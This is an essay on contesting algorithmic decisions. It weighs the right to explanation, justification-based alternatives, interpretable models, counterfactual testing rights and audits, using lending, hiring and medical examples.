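Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the right to explanation*, and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, criticise the idea of a right to an explanation. According to Huang and Grote's summary, they object that such a right demands far more transparency than people expect of service companies, government or even good science. A manager who turns a candidate down after an interview seldom explains why, and few people would say that this violates the candidate's rights. Karlan and Kugelberg consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, and conclude that in most cases it doesn't exist. Taylor would instead assess a model's effects on society.

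The objection that algorithms are held to a higher standard than people works better for hiring than for lending. American lenders must already give rejected applicants their main reasons, whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision. Stewart also gives reasons to treat algorithms differently. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer but not a formula, and one faulty formula can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. The risk of repeated mistakes is a good reason to inspect the system, but not obviously a reason to write to each person about it.

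Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives take away the individual's agency. If experts certify a model and monitor its effects, an applicant with a false record still has no part in correcting it. This is a fair point, but it supports showing her the record at least as much as it supports explaining the model. The weak point in Vredenburgh's argument is the claim that explanations are necessary. In the FCA's experiment, a plain overview of the data helped people spot errors of logic better than explanations of the algorithm did.

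Seth Lazar holds that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary by the philosophy research group MINT. His defence doesn't depend on any one person's interests. Under it, Australia's government would have had to publish its income-averaging rule even if no recipient had asked for it.

### Justifications instead of explanations

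Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a lender can comply with the law on paper while its customer learns nothing she can use. Górski would require a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument from these to the decision. The proposal follows the practice of courts, where judges justify their rulings without describing their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert still can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to justify its decision that way either.

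In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing the reason that led someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants a convenient test for an infection he may have. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal the reasons that led a model to its decision, but fail to do so. In their view, people can justify the decision without knowing those reasons, much as an appeal court reviews a trial judge's written reasons without asking what went on in the judge's mind. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it, just as doctors and patients trust paracetamol although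 scientists don't fully understand how it works.

A justification improves on an explanation only if the person who receives it can check it. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that it avoids lending to people who are likely to default, that people with missed payments default more often, and that her file shows a missed payment. She knows she never missed one, so she can dispute the record. She can also argue that a single missed payment isn't enough to justify a refusal, which she couldn't do with only a list of feature attributions. But she can't check the claim about default rates without the lender's statistics, and Germany's highest civil court has held that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to evidence that a scoring model is sound.

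Nor can she tell whether this was why the lender refused her. A lender that had turned her down because of her neighbourhood could send the same letter. Babic and colleagues admit that decision-makers can give false justifications, but answer that even a false one commits the decision-maker to a position that others can attack. This is true, but the comparison with an appeal court makes the lender's reasons seem easier to challenge than they are. An appeal judge and both sides have seen the trial record, whereas the applicant has only a letter. In a discrimination case, the complaint is often that race or age made the difference, so the decision-maker cannot defend itself with a good reason that played no part in the decision.

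Another example from Babic and colleagues shows how much a person may need to see. An algorithm ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 to black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend the ranking as the result of a lottery. The chance that a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first is about one in a hundred billion billion billion. Anyone who saw the whole queue would reject that defence at once, but Tom couldn't, because he knows only his own place.

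Górski thinks language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to keep them from inventing things, and is researching this. Babic and colleagues want people to write them instead, because facts alone can't settle which moral principle should take priority. Language models also pose a more practical risk, because one that can write a persuasive case for any decision makes it easy to produce a false justification. Leonelli proposes writing down the lender's rules before it decides anything, which would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards.

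Justification is already part of regulatory practice, at least to some extent. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for decisions that involve automated processing. European guidelines also list some of what a justification should contain, such as why the data are relevant and how the organisation built its profile of the person.

### Models simple enough to read

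The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining black-box models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share Rudin's low opinion of explanations produced after the fact, calling them "fool's gold". But they warn that a readable model is sometimes less accurate, and they want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly.

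How much accuracy developers lose by using a readable model depends on the data. For tables of recorded facts, the loss is often small. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age, sex and number of previous offences about as well as COMPAS does. Predictive multiplicity makes such results less surprising, because if very many models are equally accurate, some may well be simple. The prospects are worse for images and free text, where Babic and colleagues note that developers may struggle to find an equally good simple model, and that there may not be one.

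If a readable model made wrong decisions just two percentage points more often than a less readable one, it would make 200 extra mistakes for every 10,000 applicants. To make up for this, applicants and their advisers would have to use the model's readability to get more than 200 other mistakes corrected. Few people appeal, so that is far from certain. If the two models are equally accurate, the lender can't use accuracy to justify choosing the less readable one.

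Reading a model is also harder than it sounds. Górski uses "interpretable" for models that someone well versed in machine learning can understand. He reports that banks tend to prefer simple, sufficiently accurate models, mainly because their staff find them easier to work with. The algorithm in the FCA's experiment was simple enough to state in a sentence, yet people who read the rule missed more of its errors. Journalists, regulators and consumer groups would probably benefit more from a readable model than a single applicant would, because they can work through many invented cases and see which ones get bad results.

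SCHUFA's points table shows that a large credit bureau can use a readable score, but people still have to get false entries removed.

### Which complaints a counterfactual can support

Huang and Grote look for evidence that would help a person even if the whole model isn't readable. They go through the main grounds for contesting a decision and ask whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal each one.

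It can do so for discrimination, provided the person gets the right counterfactual. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, hiring software rejects Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is another year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact, even though software that looks for the smallest change would never report it. The usual methods for recourse would miss it too, because he can't change his race. Telling Kenji the main reason for his rejection wouldn't be enough either, because race could be a minor factor and still change the decision.

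To rule out discrimination, a tester has to change combinations of traits as well as single ones. A rejected black woman might learn that the software would still have rejected her if she had been white, and also if she had been a man. But it might have accepted a white man with the same record. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets of one or more traits to change. A computer can usually run that many cases quickly, but choosing the traits and interpreting the results is harder and takes a person. If the employer has no record of race, the tester has to change a clue to it, such as a name.

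A person can also complain that a generally reliable model is wrong about him. In Huang and Grote's hypothetical example, a hospital's model gives Yaojun a high risk of chronic fatigue, but wouldn't have if he weren't vegan. The model has picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to avoid too much iron. He can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, and his diagnosis is the overruling evidence. He can make this argument only because he knows about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia, and many patients wouldn't.

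Showing people their records works better for errors in the data, as in Aisha's case. The decision-maker has no reliable way to pick the counterfactual that would help with complaints like Kenji's and Yaojun's.

### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the affected person choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test on the model. This prevents the decision-maker from selecting a convenient explanation, and it lets the affected person draw on things that only she knows.

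But she may not realise which of those things matter. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with headaches who can't say which of her habits is causing them until a doctor asks the right questions. Following Vredenburgh, they propose that case workers who have legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people decide what to test. If few queries are available, a case worker might test the most likely suspicion first or spread the queries over different kinds of feature.

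Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if queries that work in much the same way but are mainly for testing corrected data. They also want lenders to reveal how much equally good models disagree about an applicant, and to consider facts that the model left out.

They anticipate the complaint that all this is expensive, since a lender would have to train extra models, reveal some of its secrets and read whatever applicants send in. They reply that if a decision-maker can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. That is a reasonable reply to a large bank, but it is less convincing if the alternative is a hurried employee whose judgement nobody can test at all.

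Stewart turns the idea into a detailed legal proposal. "Evidentiary rights" would let people check the data used, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test the model. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then run up to 50 tests. The tests would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. A large change in the result during testing wouldn't reverse the decision, but the organisation would have to justify it.

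Stewart gives the example of Maria, an imaginary 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring model scores at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. If she replaces the older technologies on her CV with newer ones, it rises to 0.69. The first result is good evidence that the model penalises older applicants. The second is weaker evidence because someone who knows the older tools may not know the newer ones, so the test may have changed her qualifications as well as the wording. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should make no difference to the score, and leaves those disputes to an adjudicator.

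Some of the proposed triggers would be too easy to meet, such as a change that moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Stewart estimates that about 8% of tests would trigger a review even if the threshold were 20 points. If the tests were independent, a person who ran all 50 would have about a 98% chance of at least one trigger, whether or not the decision about her was wrong. Reviewers would then learn almost nothing from someone having met the standard. Tests that turn a refusal into an approval would be more informative, particularly if the person had to say in advance what she expected to find.

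### Five ways a contest can fail

Stewart describes five ways a challenge to an AI decision can fail, and presents the right to test the model as the answer to only one of them. A challenge to the refused loan could fail in any of the five ways.

| How the contest fails | What happens to the applicant | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The lender refuses her without giving a reason | A duty to give reasons |
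| Explanation without evidence | The lender tells her about a missed payment but won't show her the entry or rescore her without it | Access to her data and what-if queries |
| Evidence without a forum | The creditor confirms that another customer missed the payment, but the lender has no appeals process | A compulsory route of appeal |
| Forum without standards | An employee hears her appeal, but no rule says what counts as proof, and the employee upholds the refusal | Published standards and past rulings |
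| Standards without remedies | The lender agrees that the record is false and leaves the refusal in place | A duty to correct the file and decide again |

The what-if query is easy to run, since a single query without the missed payment would return an approval. But it would not help an applicant whose evidence is a new job contract, because the model has no field for a contract.

The table also suggests where effort would do the most good. Rebecca Sheppard already had written proof that a debt wasn't hers, so being able to test a scoring model would have helped her little. Stewart recognises that the other failures need their own remedies but covers them only briefly, and says the cases studied can't show which failure is most common.

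### Copying, gaming and the work involved

Anyone who can query a model can try to copy it. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to copy a typical model, because they would cover less than 1% of its possible inputs. That is plausible for a complicated model but wrong for a simple one. Suppose a lender adds up points for 12 criteria, each with four possible levels. One query gives a starting score, and changing one criterion at a time to each of its other three levels takes another 36. After 37 queries, an applicant can calculate anyone's score. The lender could reply only "approve" or "refuse", which would reveal less about the model but would also hide from the applicant how close she came. Or it could publish the points table, so that queries would reveal nothing new about the model.

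Applicants might also use their queries to find out what to claim next time. Stewart replies that in the United States, testers have sent landlords paired applications since 1968 to detect discrimination, and the gaming that people predicted never happened. The comparison is imperfect, since those testers aren't trying to rent a flat for themselves. A better reply is that lenders can check most of what matters, for example by asking for payslips to confirm an applicant's income. Gaming is a more serious problem in fraud detection, where Stewart would allow only licensed representatives or other intermediaries to run tests. Huang and Grote add that well-off people tend to be better placed to adapt to a model's rules, so wider knowledge of the rules could increase inequality.

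Repeated queries can also reveal sensitive information, and the methods for protecting it require a limit on the number of queries. Such limits can obstruct legitimate complaints. Stewart would flag 100 applicants who submit identical tests as a possible attack, but a legal aid charity might submit identical tests for 100 clients refused by the same lender. Elsewhere, Stewart wants testers to share what they find. Stewart's appendix also mentions a cap of ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, so an applicant would need five months to use her 50 queries.

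The greatest cost may be labor. Stewart would reduce it by automating a standard set of tests, so that people need only request them and read a plain-language report. The cost estimate for handling requests relies partly on American credit-report disputes, at $5 to $10 each, but Sheppard's documents had no effect in that system. At $30 an hour, $10 pays for 20 minutes of someone's time. Huang and Grote want case workers, who would cost much more, but leave open how much a society should be willing to pay.

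### Audits, collective complaints and what people have tried

Audits can find errors even when nobody objects. Of the lender's 1,000 refusals, 50 were wrong. If those 50 applicants appealed as rarely as American patients do, about six would come forward. An auditor who checked a random sample of 200 refusals against payslips and court records would expect to find ten wrong ones. If several involved customers who shared a name with another customer, the lender could search for every such pair and correct the files of people who had never complained.

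An audit of the model alone would miss these errors, because the model is working properly on false data. Stewart points out that an applicant cannot get her own refusal overturned by citing an audit that found, say, a 3% gap between groups. Huang and Grote point out that a model can treat two groups equally well on average and still discriminate against one person. Audits and tests by individuals therefore catch partly different mistakes. They also depend on each other. A company could program its test page to behave better than the real system, as carmakers did with emissions tests, and Stewart relies on unannounced audits to catch this.

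Audits can fail in practice as well. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits, and began enforcing this in 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the missing audits don't prove that anyone broke the law.

Collective complaints spread the work over many people and can end a faulty rule for everyone, as happened when a court ruled against Arkansas's care algorithm. They are poorly suited to an error in one person's file, such as a missed payment that belongs to a stranger. Someone also has to notice the pattern first, which tests by individuals could help with.

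The proposals for what-if queries, repeated counterfactuals and evidentiary rights have not been put into practice. Huang and Grote, Freiesleben and colleagues, and Stewart report no trials with real applicants. Researchers have studied software that offers people several counterfactuals or lets them explore their own, but according to Huang and Grote, those studies were aimed at recourse.

One job applicant has shown that people can test an automated decision by changing a single detail, without waiting for a legal right to do so. In 2020 she applied to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, which rejected her immediately. She applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The American employment regulator sued on behalf of more than 200 rejected applicants, and in 2023 the company settled for $365,000. Her test was enough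 to expose the software's rule because the rule was a simple age limit.
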